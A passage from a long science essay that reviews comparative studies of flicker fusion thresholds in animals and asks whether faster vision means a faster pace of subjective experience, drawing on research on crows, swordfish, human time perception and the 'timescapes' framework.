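The two figures for mammals differ most, probably because the samples contain different animals. Lafitte and colleagues left out humans, and nocturnal mice and rats were among the species researchers had tested most often.

The earlier study's insect average of 166 Hz wrongly includes a value of 400 Hz for the black fire beetle, the highest threshold in the collection. Lafitte and colleagues point out that this measurement came from the beetle's pit organ, which senses heat. Without it, the average falls to 145 Hz, still far above that of any other class.

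Lafitte and colleagues also tested body size and found no significant effect, but limitations of the test weaken this as evidence against the 2013 result. They had too little information on the size and diet of insects and crustaceans, so they left both groups out and ran the test on 79 values. They also sorted animals into five broad size bands, such as 1 gram to 1 kilogram, which discards most of the detail. Their model also allowed for differences between classes, so if small size helps explain why birds see faster flicker than sharks, that effect would appear as a difference between classes.

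### Flight, hunting and habitat light

The largest comparison, *Pace of ecology drives the tempo of visual perception across the animal kingdom*, appeared in *Nature Ecology & Evolution* in 2026. Haarlem, Healy and their colleagues analysed 237 species. Haarlem's thesis contains an earlier version with 229 species from 15 classes, including 60 insects, 43 ray-finned fishes, 17 birds and 17 mammals.

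Haarlem expected vision to be fastest in animals whose view changes quickly as they move and feed. He sorted species by whether they fly, live on land or live in water, and by feeding strategy. Active foragers pursue moving food, ambush hunters keep still until food comes to them, and grazers search for food that stays put or drifts, such as plants and plankton. He also analyzed light levels in the habitat, body length, and whether an animal searches for food on a surface or through a volume of air or water.

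Flicker thresholds averaged 129 Hz in flying species, 61 Hz in land species and 40 Hz in aquatic species. Ambush hunters averaged 32 Hz, compared with 67 Hz for active foragers and 77 Hz for grazers. Species from bright habitats averaged 88 Hz, and those from dim habitats averaged 45 Hz.

The groups behind these averages overlap. A falcon, for example, flies, hunts actively and lives in bright light. Haarlem used a regression to separate the factors. He analysed the logarithm of CFF, so each factor multiplies the threshold. In his best model, with the other factors equal, a flying animal has 2.9 times the CFF of an aquatic animal and 1.6 times the CFF of a land animal. An animal in a dim habitat has about 60 percent of the CFF of one in a bright habitat, and an ambush hunter has about half the CFF of an active forager.

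The model predicts 138 Hz for any active forager that flies in bright light. Two dragonfly entries fit that description, one at 240 Hz and the other at 56 Hz. Species typically differ from the prediction by a factor of about 1.7 in either direction, so an animal's way of life gives only a rough idea of its threshold.

Haarlem identifies habitat light as the strongest correlate of CFF. Habitat light had the strongest statistical support in the model with all 229 species. But in the model that excluded the 16 species from thinly sampled classes, CFF differed more between flying and aquatic animals than between animals from bright and dim habitats.

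Haarlem found significantly higher thresholds in flying species than in land species in both bright and dim habitats. He compared the habitats separately to check whether flying animals have high thresholds simply because so many of them are active by day. In dim habitats, the values in his list average about 108 Hz for the 18 flying species and 38 Hz for the 21 land species.

Flight is harder to separate from ancestry. Every flying species in the sample is a bird or an insect, so something else about those two groups could have produced their fast vision. The estimated importance of ancestry also depends on which animals are in the analysis. In the seven well-sampled classes, movement, feeding and light accounted for 57 percent of the variation, and adding class raised this to only 60 percent. With all 15 classes, the same three factors accounted for 18 percent, and adding class raised this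 to 90 percent. The eight added classes contain one to three species each, including one starfish, one jellyfish and one snail. Haarlem considers the estimate from the smaller set more reliable and reports that a fuller analysis using the family tree left his main conclusions unchanged.

The published study found the same broad pattern, according to Trinity College Dublin. CFFs were about twice as high in flying animals as in others, and generally higher in species active in bright light. Pursuit predators also had significantly higher thresholds than species that eat stationary or slow-moving food. Haarlem's thesis had found no such difference between active foragers and grazers (p = 0.93), but his active group was broad enough to include both the peregrine falcon (129 Hz) and the river lamprey (24 Hz), so it could easily have hidden an advantage specific to fast pursuit.

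Body length was not significant in any of the thesis's models. The data table lists one butterfly as 2.68 metres long, evidently by mistake, but one wrong entry among 229 would be unlikely to hide a strong effect. The 2026 study did find an effect of size in water, where smaller and more manoeuvrable species tended to have faster vision. This is broadly consistent with the 2013 result, since the heaviest animals in that sample were all marine.

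The rule "small body, high metabolism, fast eyes" therefore holds less generally than the 2013 result suggested. The evidence for an effect of body size now comes mainly from aquatic animals. The effect of metabolism may be real, but none of the larger comparisons described here tested it, so the evidence for it still comes from 34 vertebrates. This weakens the argument about experience, because metabolism affects the whole body, including parts of the brain not involved in sight, whereas habitat light acts mainly on the eyes.

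### Autrum's hypothesis and the cost of speed

Around 1950, the German zoologist Hansjochem Autrum found that fast insects active by day, such as honeybees and dragonflies, had eyes with much higher temporal resolution than slow nocturnal insects, such as crickets and stick insects. Autrum's hypothesis, as biologists now call it, is that evolution matches the speed of an animal's eyes to its way of life. Fast vision uses a lot of energy, so natural selection favours it only in animals that live fast enough for the benefit to outweigh the energy used.

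Faster vision takes more energy, because nerve cells use more of it when they process signals faster. Some animals use energy to speed up their eyes in particular. Swordfish warm their eyes, which raises their flicker fusion threshold, and blowflies warm tissues in the head. Male flies of some species have a "love spot", a region of the eye specialised for following the movements of females. These adaptations can make vision faster without a matching change in the rest of the animal.

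Healy and colleagues describe how the tiger beetle chases prey in bursts. Its vision is too slow to keep up while it runs, so it has to stop and find the prey again before resuming the chase.

Faster vision is also less sensitive to dim light. Photons arrive at random, so a count that averages *N* photons typically varies by about √*N*. Suppose a small patch of retina catches 10,000 photons a second by day. In ten milliseconds it catches about 100, give or take 10, so the random variation is 10 percent. At dusk, with a hundredth of the light, it catches about one photon in the same time, give or take one, so the random variation is 100 percent and hides real changes in brightness.

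An eye can reduce the variation to 10 percent again by adding up light for a full second, but that would blur any fast flicker. It could instead pool the signals from 100 such patches, which would keep its speed but lose spatial detail. Most nocturnal species seem to add up light over long periods. Haarlem suggests that flying animals in dim habitats keep their fast vision and give up some sharpness, because slow vision would be dangerous in flight.

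Researchers find the slowest vision in slow animals that live in the dark, as expected from the trade-off. In the University of Galway's *Fast-paced lives demand faster vision*, Healy puts the limit at fewer than ten flashes a second for the escolar, a deep-sea fish, and at only a couple for deep-sea isopods, relatives of woodlice. The swordfish is a fast predator with heated eyes, but it often hunts in dim water, and its threshold is only 22 Hz.

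Autrum's hypothesis can easily be reconciled with many possible results, so any one of them gives it only limited support. Haarlem had predicted that grazers would fall between ambush hunters and active foragers. When grazers' thresholds turned out to be as high as those of active foragers, he suggested that prey need fast vision to escape. That is plausible, but he could also have explained a low average by saying that grazers don't have to chase their food. The results for flight and habitat light are better evidence because researchers had predicted them in advance.

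### Close relatives

Comparisons between related species have fewer confounds, especially if one laboratory measured them all. Related animals share much of their anatomy, and a single team is likely to use similar lamps and criteria.

Potier and colleagues compared three birds of prey. In Haarlem's list, the thresholds are 129 Hz for the peregrine falcon, 102 Hz for the saker falcon and 81 Hz for Harris's hawk. The peregrine hunts other birds in flight, while Harris's hawk moves more slowly and eats mainly mammals on the ground. Autrum's hypothesis predicts this order, though three species are too few to establish a trend.

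In a study of six bull ant species, all from one genus, those from bright habitats have higher thresholds (152, 163 and 189 Hz) than those from dim habitats (73, 85 and 125 Hz). Haarlem counts all six as land animals, yet the highest of their thresholds exceeds that of every bird in the list, so an animal does not need to fly to have a very high CFF.

Metabolism and body size sometimes explain little of the difference in threshold between species. Guinea pigs have a threshold of 50 Hz and golden-mantled ground squirrels 120 Hz. Both are ERG values from the same source, though Healy and colleagues thought the guinea pig test might have missed the true maximum. The two rodents have almost the same metabolic rate per gram, and both weigh well under a kilogram. In the 2013 formula, metabolism and body mass together account for less than 1 Hz of the 70 Hz gap. Habitat light accounts for 41 Hz,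 because Healy and colleagues class the ground squirrel's habitat as bright and the guinea pig's as dim. The remaining 28 Hz is unexplained.

The same source gives a threshold of only 60 Hz for the American red squirrel, which weighs as much as the ground squirrel, is also active by day, and has more than twice the metabolic rate per gram.

The reported thresholds are 27 Hz for the rainbow trout and 72 Hz for the Atlantic salmon, but much of this gap may be due to the method or the age of the fish. The trout figure comes from behavioural tests in a study of how young trout develop, whereas the salmon figure is an ERG value. An ERG study of the brook trout, which belongs to the same family, found 71 Hz.

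### The limits of pooled data

The rainbow trout figure also affects the larger analyses. Haarlem classes the rainbow trout as living in dim habitats, and the brook trout and salmon as living in bright ones. If the rainbow trout's low value is an effect of the method, it still counts in his model as evidence that dim habitats are associated with slow vision.

Researchers sometimes disagree about whether a species' habitat is bright or dim. Inger and colleagues class the harp seal, the domestic cat and the tiger salamander as living in bright habitats, while Healy and colleagues class all three as living in dim ones. Habitat light has a strong effect on flicker thresholds in all of these comparisons, so the disagreements probably don't overturn the result, but they make the size of the effect less certain.

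The collections also record different thresholds for the same animal. Inger and colleagues took the average threshold in bright light, while Healy and colleagues took the maximum. The harp seal appears at 22.5 Hz in one collection and 32.7 Hz in the other. None of the comparative models includes the size, colour or retinal position of the test light as a separate factor. Nor do they include viewing distance, which *Neuropsychological and Neurophysiological Mechanisms behind Flickering Light Stimulus Processing* also lists as an influence on whether people see flicker.

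Some apparent differences between species may be differences between measurements of the same species. Haarlem lists the northern tree shrew at 60 Hz and the common tree shrew at 90 Hz. The second figure comes from Healy and colleagues, who took it from a study with the northern tree shrew in its title, so both values may well belong to one species. A second measurement would often expose such problems, but 133 of the 156 species that Lafitte and colleagues found had been measured in only one study.

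Large samples can also contain less independent evidence than their size suggests. Eleven of Haarlem's 33 ambush hunters are anole lizards from a single genus. He gives them all the same codes for movement, feeding and habitat light, yet their thresholds range from 26 to 70 Hz.

The flying group depends even more heavily on one source. A 2020 study of butterflies and moths by Chatterjee and colleagues supplied the thresholds for 26 of Haarlem's 60 flying species. Those 26 average 170 Hz, while the other 34 average 97 Hz, still well above the 61 Hz average for land animals. Haarlem also counts all 26 as grazers. Without them, the average for grazers would fall from 77 to 56 Hz, below the 67 Hz of active foragers. The insects may really have such fast vision, but if the study's lamps or scoring raised its values, the error affects nearly half the flying group.

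## Whether a fast eye shows a fast mind

Flicker thresholds describe what an animal's eyes can follow. Premise 3 is the broader claim that animals with finer visual resolution also have faster conscious processing in general. Researchers have no direct measure of the speed of conscious processing, even in people, so the case for the premise depends on evolutionary reasoning and indirect evidence from other senses, quick reactions and human perception.

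Some biologists who compile thresholds claim much less. Andrew Jackson, a zoologist who worked on the 2013 comparison of 34 vertebrates, says in Gizmodo's *How do animals perceive time* that he is less interested in the passage of time than in how fast animals perceive the "instantaneous world" and react to it. Yet Healy and colleagues go slightly beyond the eye in the 2013 paper when they use the maximum CFF as a proxy for the temporal resolution of "the sensory system", since a flickering lamp tests only vision.

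The team that measured the flycatcher's threshold published a video of two bluebottles that plays once with the caption "as seen by the human eye" and again at 40 percent speed, "as seen by the flycatcher". That speed is close to the ratio of the human threshold to the flycatcher's, 60 to 146. Jason Schukraft describes the video in *Does critical flicker-fusion frequency track the subjective experience of time?*, a 2020 essay for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares the welfare of different species. He takes it as a sign that the team believe the bird has a faster rate of subjective experience than a person.

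### The evolutionary argument

Fast vision is worth the energy it uses only if seeing in finer detail helps an animal act better. Schukraft distinguishes cases where the action is a reflex from cases where it requires a conscious decision. In the second case, much of that energy would be wasted if deliberation were slow, so selection should speed up vision and deliberation together.

He draws partly on Bartosz Jura of the Nalecz Institute of Biocybernetics and Biomedical Engineering. Jura notes that evolution seems to have tuned how long a visual impression persists in each species. Jura finds it reasonable to assume that evolution has also tuned other contents of consciousness, "in accord with the visual system's CFF", so that each lasts as long as is useful to the animal. He concludes that subjective time probably flows at different rates in different species.

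Jura's reasoning doesn't clearly lead to a single rate for the whole mind. He expects each type of content to last in proportion to the intervals between the events it concerns. For a flycatcher's vision, those events are an insect's turns, which come many times a second, whereas an injury can matter to the same bird for days. If evolution fits each kind of experience to its own events, pain could run much more slowly than sight, and the CFF would reflect only the pace of sight.

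The philosopher Valtteri Arstila makes a similar proposal about people who report that time slowed down in an accident. He suggests that their vision becomes finer because all their neural processing speeds up, including attention. If attention didn't speed up too, they would receive extra information that they couldn't grasp. His proposal concerns a brief change within one person, and it assumes that vision does become finer in such moments, which experimenters have tried to test.

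The evolutionary argument that a slow mind would waste a fast eye is also open to question, because fast sampling improves the information on which a slow decision depends. An animal might need fast vision to register exactly how an insect is moving, then take a few hundred milliseconds to decide where to intercept it. The argument works better where the animal must make a new decision for each new piece of information, but few conscious decisions can be like that at 138 flashes a second.

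An animal's CFF at a given moment can't set the pace of its experience. When someone dims the lights in a room, her CFF falls, and she finds it harder to follow a fly in flight. But Schukraft points out that the fly doesn't seem to speed up, or if it does, the rest of her experience doesn't, since the pitch of the fly's buzz stays the same. He allows that an animal's maximum CFF might still reflect the pace of its experience, if some feature of its nervous system limits both.

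### The timing of the other senses

If a nervous system has a general speed, its senses should have similar temporal limits. The best human evidence for this comes from judgments of order. An experimenter presents two tones, two lights or two taps on the skin in quick succession and asks which came first. The temporal-order threshold is the shortest interval at which a person can answer correctly. Fink and colleagues, whom Schukraft cites, reported that this threshold is about the same for hearing, sight and touch. The psychologist Marc Wittmann reported the same thing ten years later.

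The shortest gap a person can detect depends on the sense being tested. A person with good hearing can detect a silence of two or three milliseconds in a burst of noise. A light flickering at the human threshold of 60 Hz is dark for about eight milliseconds in each cycle, if it is on and off for equal times, and most people see any faster flicker as steady light. The ear therefore preserves finer timing than the eye, yet people need a similar interval, usually some tens of milliseconds, to judge which of two sounds or two lights came first.

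One explanation is that judgments of order depend on a later stage of processing that the senses share, and that this stage is slower than the ear or the eye. That would support Brecher's old idea of a common pace, at least for one task, but it would also mean that the speed of a sense organ doesn't reveal that pace. A listener who can hear a three-millisecond gap needs a much longer interval between two sounds to tell which came first. A flicker test resembles the gap test more than the order test, because the observer only has to notice that the light isn't steady. Temporal-order thresholds for flycatchers and pigeons would therefore be better evidence for premise 3 than their CFFs.

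There is little evidence from other species on whether an animal with one fast sense tends to have others. Schukraft notes that songbirds have excellent temporal resolution in both sight and hearing. In some crustaceans sight and smell are both slow, and in some insects both are fast. He knew of no large systematic study that compares the senses across species. Even a strong correlation between the speeds of different senses would have two possible explanations. A fast brain might speed up all the senses, or an animal with a fast way of life might need each sense to be fast for a separate reason. A songbird, for example, needs fast sight to catch insects and fast hearing to follow rapid song.

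Animals that rely little on sight create a further problem. Bats hunt by echoes, rats explore with their whiskers and guinea pigs depend heavily on smell. Schukraft argues that low flicker thresholds in such animals probably don't show that their experience runs slowly, since a bat that hears with fine timing gets the same advantage in the dark that a falcon gets from its eyes. He would restrict the inference to animals that live in bright places and learn about the world mainly by sight. The restriction is sensible, but it means that a low CFF often wouldn't be evidence of a slow mind, even though a high one would still be evidence of a fast mind. The thresholds therefore couldn't be used to rank most nocturnal or deep-sea species.

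### Reactions without experience

When a person touches a hot stove, a spinal reflex pulls her hand away before she feels any pain. Schukraft uses this reflex to show how fast sensing can benefit an animal without making its experience faster.

His other examples involve vision. A hummingbird moving between flowers is helped by flight-stabilising mechanisms that probably operate below conscious awareness. Flies seem to use fairly simple, hardwired rules to start a chase and track their target. In people, visual information can make the brain more alert and direct attention to a place even when the person is not aware of seeing anything. Such mechanisms work better with finer timing, so natural selection could produce very high flicker thresholds in animals that have no conscious experience, or whose experience is no faster than a human's.

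This explanation competes with the evolutionary argument, and comparisons across species can't show which is correct. Flying animals have higher thresholds than animals that walk or swim, but that pattern would appear whether flight required fast conscious decisions or fast unconscious steering.

Schukraft therefore adds the condition that the animal's behaviour should be flexible. A golden-mantled ground squirrel has a CFF of about 120 Hz. When it spots a predator, it has to work out whether the predator has seen it and whether it can get back to its burrow in time. It also has to decide whether to give an alarm call, and which of several calls suits the predator's type and position. More subjective time for these decisions could save its life. The tsetse fly also has very fast vision, but its behaviour is probably more rigid. If its nervous system fixes most of its responses in advance,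 it has little to deliberate about, and its high threshold is weaker evidence of fast experience.

The condition excludes many of the species with the highest thresholds, since insects have the highest average of any class. An animal that meets the condition would benefit from faster deliberation, but it may not have evolved it. The American red squirrel's threshold is only half the ground squirrel's, but there is no obvious reason to think that it assesses a threat such as a hawk at half the speed.

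Schukraft estimated a 71 percent chance that species differ characteristically in how fast they experience time. If they do, he put the chance that CFF correlates with the difference at 55 percent under ideal conditions and only 1 percent under all conditions. His overall estimate that CFF roughly tracks subjective time under ideal conditions is therefore 39 percent (0.71 × 0.55). These are personal judgments, and "roughly tracks" is a weak relation. He warns that even if the relation holds, twice the CFF need not mean twice the rate of experience.

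### Unseen flicker in the cortex

Colour flicker shows how far a fast signal can travel through a brain without reaching awareness. When a light alternates between red and green of equal brightness, a person sees the colours change at low rates, but sees one steady mixed colour at about 25 alternations a second or more. Donner notes that nerve cells still carry the invisible flicker at least as far as the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. In 2007, Yi Jiang, Ke Zhou and Sheng He reported from scans of human brains that several areas of the visual cortex responded differently to invisible colour flicker and to a matched steady light, although the people saw no difference.

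The human cortex can follow changes that the person never sees, so a fast response in the cortex does not by itself show fast experience. In animal studies, an electroretinogram measures only the eye's response, and a recording from the brain would be only somewhat better evidence.

The retina does most of the blurring when brightness flickers, but the limit for colour flicker lies somewhere after the primary visual cortex. Colour fusion may therefore be the better guide to the pace of conscious vision. In people, it occurs at less than half the rate of brightness fusion.

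A trained bird's behavioural threshold depends on more than its eye. The flycatcher has to choose the flickering lamp, so information about a 138 Hz flicker must reach the parts of its brain that control the choice. A defender of premise 3 might cite this, but the information needn't arrive as 138 separate events each second. Early visual cells could detect the flicker and pass on a steady signal that the lamp is flickering. Human experience suggests something similar. People see a lamp at 50 Hz as unsteady or shimmering, but they can't count its flashes or follow them one by one. They experience the light as flickering without experiencing fifty distinct moments of light each second.

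### The swordfish

The swordfish is a useful test case because an individual fish's flicker threshold can change. A modified eye muscle warms its eyes and brain to about 10 to 15°C above the temperature of the surrounding water. Kerstin Fritsches, Richard Brill and Eric Warrant reported in 2005 that warming the retina greatly improves its temporal resolution. Depending on how deep the fish dives, warm eyes can have more than ten times the temporal resolution of eyes at water temperature.

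Suppose the heater failed during a deep dive and the fish's CFF fell to a tenth of its usual value. If felt time were proportional to CFF, the fish would live through one felt second for every ten it had before. Most people would find it hard to believe that a change in the eyes alone could do this. Warming also speeds up the responses of an isolated frog retina, which has no experiences.

But the swordfish heats its brain as well as its eyes, so any thinking it does would probably be slower if it were colder. If its brain speeds up two- to threefold for each 10°C, as amphibian photoreceptors do, warming it by 10 to 15°C would make it between 2 and 5.2 times as fast (2¹ = 2 and 3^1.5 ≈ 5.2). The retina becomes more than ten times as fast. On these assumptions, the flicker threshold would rise with the speed of the brain but would exaggerate the change about twofold or more.

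The swordfish gives some support to the evolutionary argument, since an animal that needs fast vision uses energy to warm its brain as well as its eyes. But the heater might warm the brain only because it is nearby. The swordfish is also an odd example of a fast mind, because even with the heater its recorded threshold is only 22 Hz, about a third of the human figure. If experienced speed were proportional to CFF, one of the ocean's fastest hunters would experience life more slowly than a human does.

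### Crows that choose in a quarter of a second

A more direct test of premise 3 is to measure how quickly animals make decisions about what they see. Philipp Schmidbauer and Andreas Nieder of the University of Tübingen did this with two male carrion crows in a study published in *Science* in October 2026. According to *Two Crows Took a Classic Psychology Test* (Cockerill, 2026), each crow faced a touchscreen full of dots, some of which moved left or right. The bird earned a mealworm by pecking a target on the side that matched the movement. The experimenters let it take its time because they wanted it to answer when it was confident.

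The crows answered in about 235 milliseconds on average, roughly half the time that people and monkeys had needed in earlier experiments. *Krähen entscheiden doppelt so schnell wie Menschen und Affen* (2026), the university's press release on idw, reports that they were correct nearly 100 percent of the time when the motion was clear, and more often than chance even when it was hard to see.

Schmidbauer and Nieder then used implanted electrodes to record 248 nerve cells in a part of the crow's brain that plays a role similar to the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and decisions in mammals. About 70 milliseconds after the dots began to move, the cells responded differently to different directions. idw reports that the cells' activity then built up step by step until it reached a limit and the bird indicated its choice, in line with established models of how primates decide.

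This result concerns more than the eye, and it suggests that at least one kind of bird decides about twice as fast as a person. But two birds of one species can't show that decision speed and flicker threshold rise together, even though many songbirds, which include crows, have thresholds about twice the human one. Each crow had also trained for more than 100 sessions, which may have made the task closer to a habit, and the human and monkey figures came from other experiments.

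Crows may also decide faster because their brains are small, which leaves signals less distance to travel. In an earlier paper that Cockerill quotes, Nieder described corvid brains as small and densely packed, with about twice as many neurons as a primate brain of the same mass. The Transmitter's *Crows have brains ‘in the fast lane’* (2026) adds that crows and mammals last shared an ancestor more than 300 million years ago, and that crows lack the layered cortex of mammals. With so many differences between the two brains, nobody can attribute the faster decisions to faster eyes.

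The 235 milliseconds are also a delay, which is different from a rate. A football match broadcast five seconds late still plays at normal speed, and halving the delay would not change that speed. Likewise, an animal that decides sooner after an event than a human does may still experience events at the same rate as a human, with a shorter lag.

Whether the crows consciously saw the dots before they pecked is a separate question. *Tübingen researchers show conscious processes in birds’ brains for the first time* (University of Tübingen, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which Nieder's group recorded crows' behaviour and brain activity together and found signs that the birds consciously perceive what their senses take in. But an animal with conscious vision can still make some choices before it consciously sees what it is responding to.

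### The speed of conscious perception

The neuroscientist Stephen Fleming and the philosopher Matthias Michel argue that human conscious perception is slow. They estimate that it generally does not occur until about 350 milliseconds after a stimulus appears. If crows were equally slow, the two birds in Tübingen would have pecked more than 100 milliseconds before they consciously saw which way the dots were moving.

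Fleming and Michel rely on postdiction, in which a later stimulus changes how someone perceives an earlier one. A shape that appears 70 milliseconds after a target can make the target seem never to have been there. A rectangle that appears 200 milliseconds after two aligned lines can make the lines look misaligned. In some experiments with a rapid series of small line patterns, a pattern that arrives up to 450 milliseconds later alters what people see. Fleming and Michel reason that if a later stimulus can change an experience, the experience can't have been complete before that stimulus arrived.

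They infer that consciousness is too slow to guide movements from moment to moment. They think it helps with planning instead, because a planner has to keep track of which of the brain's representations describe the real world and which describe imagined possibilities. If they are right, unconscious processes could guide the fast pursuits of flycatchers and dragonflies, much as the rival to the evolutionary argument supposes. A high CFF would then be evidence about processes that have little to do with experience.

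The philosopher Ian Phillips replies that the argument wrongly assumes that conscious perception of a target has a single speed and that a signal becomes conscious at one definite moment. He cites evidence that people detect a target, especially a moving one, before they can identify its features, and that some features take longer to identify than others. He suggests that people become conscious of a target quickly but incompletely, and that the brain then adds to and revises the experience. On this view, the rectangle changes an experience that has already begun.

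Experiments on the disappearing targets support Phillips to some extent. Joel Lachter and colleagues asked people to judge whether displays contained a target. People did much better when they answered at once than when they answered slowly, so some information about the target was briefly available and then lost. Fleming and Michel could reply that unconscious perception guided the quick answers. Phillips thinks it is too early to assume this, because researchers still dispute many of the standard examples of unconscious control. One is blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond to things they say they can't see.

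Phillips's view makes the evolutionary argument more plausible, since conscious vision might guide fast actions after all. But premise 3 seems to need a single speed of conscious processing for the flicker threshold to track, and there may be no such speed if motion, colour and fine detail reach consciousness at different speeds. The difficulty is worse for pain. People who touch something scalding often notice the contact before the burn hurts, so even two sensations from the same finger can reach consciousness at different times.

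Further evidence for several speeds comes from experiments in which one eye sees a picture while the other sees flashing patterns that keep the picture out of awareness. *Deciphering temporal scales of visual awareness* reports results that supported the researchers' prediction that a face would be slow to break through when the patterns flashed four times a second. When people had to find a dim target in one of four places, they were slowest at ten flashes a second. The first rate fits the researchers' estimate that some contents of experience extend over 300 to 500 milliseconds. Both rates are far below the human flicker threshold and could not be calculated from it.

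### Timescapes

In "Timescapes of non-human experience" (*Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, June 2026), Ishan Singhal, the philosopher Jonathan Birch and the neuroscientist Anil Seth proposed a way to study how animals experience time without reducing it to a single speed. LSE's *New paper explores how animals experience time* (2026) defines a timescape as the characteristic way an animal's perceptual contents are organised, combined and revised over time.

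Singhal, Birch and Seth divide a timescape into five aspects. The table describes each one with a kind of experiment that could probe it.

| Aspect | What it covers | A possible experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronisation | How signals combine into a single moment | Vary the delay between a flash and a click and find when they stop seeming simultaneous |
| Revision | How later input changes the perception of an earlier event | Show two still images in succession and find the intervals at which they look like one moving object |
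| Attention | How long attention stays on one thing, and how it shifts | Show two targets in quick succession and find when the animal misses the second |
| Persistence | How long a content lasts after the stimulus has stopped | Remove an image and test how long some trace of it remains |
| Stability | How long one interpretation lasts before another replaces it | Show an ambiguous figure and time the switches |

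Many of the relevant experiments use illusions, because an illusion can reveal how an animal's nervous system combines events even when the animal can't describe them. *Time May Move Differently Through Animal Minds* compares several species this way. In the flash-lag illusion, a briefly flashed object seems to trail behind a moving one although the two are level. Macaques see a smaller gap than people do. Humans and mice both see two still images shown in succession as a single moving object if the interval between them is suitable, and the suitable intervals are shorter for humans. When a burst of noise interrupts a sound, people can hear the sound as continuing through it. Ground squirrels and starlings do too, but only across much shorter interruptions.

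In people, illusions of this kind typically depend on intervals of 100 to 450 milliseconds, according to The Debrief. A light flickering at the human threshold completes 6 to 27 cycles in that time. Whatever produces the illusions works over much longer intervals than a flicker test measures, which helps explain why Singhal, Birch and Seth call flicker thresholds "uninformative", even in humans, about how perception anticipates, organises and revises its contents. They also regard the thresholds as measures of retinal sensitivity only. This is nearly true of ERG values but slightly overstated for behavioural tests, because processing after the retina may also limit the flicker a trained animal can detect.

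Macaques and humans have almost the same behavioural flicker threshold, 61 and 60 Hz, but the flash-lag illusion differs between them. The Debrief also reports that single species perform very differently across tasks. If an animal can be quick to revise what it sees but slow to shift its attention, one number can't describe how fast its mind works.

CFF could still correlate with parts of a timescape across species, even though it can't describe the whole. The sound experiments fit premise 3 fairly well, since at least one ground squirrel species has a very high CFF and ground squirrels bridge only short interruptions. The comparison with mice, which are mostly nocturnal, may fit it too. But three or four comparisons are far too few to establish a trend, and the experimenters chose these species for other reasons.

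The framework does make premise 3 easier to test. Researchers could choose a dozen species with known flicker thresholds, some with close relatives that have much slower eyes, and measure all five aspects in each, using sound and touch as well as sight. If premise 3 is true, species with high thresholds will have short intervals on most of the tests, including those that don't involve the eyes. If only the visual intervals are shorter, the flycatcher probably has a fast visual system but an otherwise ordinary mind.

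## Whether flicker thresholds and felt duration change together

People, unlike pied flycatchers, can tell us whether time seems slow to them. If people's temporal resolution rose whenever time seemed to slow down, the flycatcher's high threshold would be some evidence that it experiences more time in each second. Psychologists have looked for such a link by dropping people from a tower, showing them unexpected pictures and asking them to prepare quick movements. Dimming the lights also changes a person's CFF, which provides a simpler, everyday case.

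### Dimmed light

By the Ferry–Porter law, a person whose threshold is 60 Hz outdoors on an overcast day has a threshold of about 26 Hz in a living room that evening. If felt time were proportional to CFF, three hours in the living room would feel like 80 minutes outdoors, and speech and music would seem more than twice as fast as normal. People would surely notice, since they can remember how the same voices sounded that afternoon, but nobody reports this.

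The drop can be steeper in other animals. Schukraft's essay for Rethink Priorities cites mouse thresholds of 44.4 Hz in bright light and 18.4 Hz in dim light. If felt duration changed in proportion to the threshold, each second would feel less than half as long to a mouse that ran from a lit room into a dark cupboard.

Schukraft thinks a fly in a dim room looks blurrier, not faster. He also cites the unchanged pitch of its buzz, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The inner ear sorts sounds by pitch before they reach the brain, so pitch might stay the same even if experience did slow down. Tempo is a better guide, and a song doesn't seem to speed up when someone dims the lights.

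So a person's CFF at a given moment doesn't set the pace of her experience. Schukraft replies that only her maximum threshold in good light could matter, and walking into a dark room doesn't lower that maximum. Similarly, you can learn much more about a car's engine from its top speed on a dry road than from its speed on ice. The maximum might share a cause with the pace of experience, or evolution might have raised both together.

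The reply is coherent, but if the threshold can halve without any change in felt time, seeing faster flicker does not in itself lengthen experience. The maximum threshold can then only be a sign of something else, and that connection needs its own evidence. For the connection to be causal, something in the brain must also help set the maximum, but the noise experiments Donner describes suggest that most of the blur arises in the retina.

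Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman (2007), in *Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?*, argue that the limit on flicker fusion lies in the brain. They point out that many medications change people's thresholds, and that some retinal cells in cats can follow flicker at 95 to 120 Hz. Neither fact is decisive, because a drug might change pupil size or a person's readiness to report flicker, and human retinas may differ from those of cats. Still, the brain may well contribute to the limit.

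If the flicker threshold reflects a maximum speed of experience, that maximum can also vary within one person. *Critical Flicker Fusion Frequency* describes Simonson and Brožek's 1952 proposal that a falling threshold indicates fatigue in the central nervous system. If felt time followed the maximum, hours should seem to pass quickly for tired people, but most of them would not describe a long afternoon at work that way.

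### A fall from a tower

A stricter test would keep the lighting constant and change the pace of experience. Survivors of car crashes and climbing falls often say that time slowed down. If a person's whole mind sped up by a third and she could still separate the same number of flashes per second of felt time, she could separate a third more flashes per second of clock time. Stetson and colleagues looked for such a gain in people falling from a tower at an amusement park in Dallas.

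Each person fell backwards for 31 metres, which took 2.49 seconds, and landed in a net. A device on the forearm showed a random two-digit number on two grids of small lights. Each digit alternated with its negative, so that the lit dots went dark and the dark dots lit up. The number is easy to read at slow rates, but at faster rates the two images blend into an even glow that looks the same for every number.

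This test required people to identify a number, whereas a standard CFF test only requires them to notice that a light is flickering. Identifying the number becomes impossible at much lower rates, so this was not a standard CFF test, although Schukraft describes it as a measurement of CFF. Before the fall, the researchers found thresholds for 20 people by shortening the cycle six milliseconds at a time until the person failed three times in a row. The average cycle at threshold was 47 milliseconds (about 21 cycles a second) for the 13 people tested by day and 33 milliseconds (about 30 cycles a second) for the seven tested at night. The night group may have done better because the lights stood out more against the dark.

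During the fall, the researchers ran the display six milliseconds faster than each person's threshold. They calculated that people whose vision had sped up by 36 percent would score 79 percent on average. The actual scores were far lower, and no better than those of a control group who did the task on the ground, whose wrists the researchers jerked slightly to match the landing. Both groups beat the 10 percent expected from guessing, perhaps through practice or because the jerk spread successive images apart.

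A 36 percent gain in resolution is therefore very unlikely, but a small gain could have gone unnoticed, because resolution had to improve by about 14 percent by day, or 22 percent at night, just to bring the digits back to the old threshold.

The 36 percent figure comes from only seven of the participants. After watching someone else fall, they imagined falling themselves and timed the imagined fall with a stopwatch, averaging 2.17 seconds. After their own fall, they timed it from memory, averaging 2.96 seconds. The difference was statistically significant on a one-tailed test (p < 0.03). The true duration lies between the two averages, and about two-fifths of the difference arose because the first estimate was too short.

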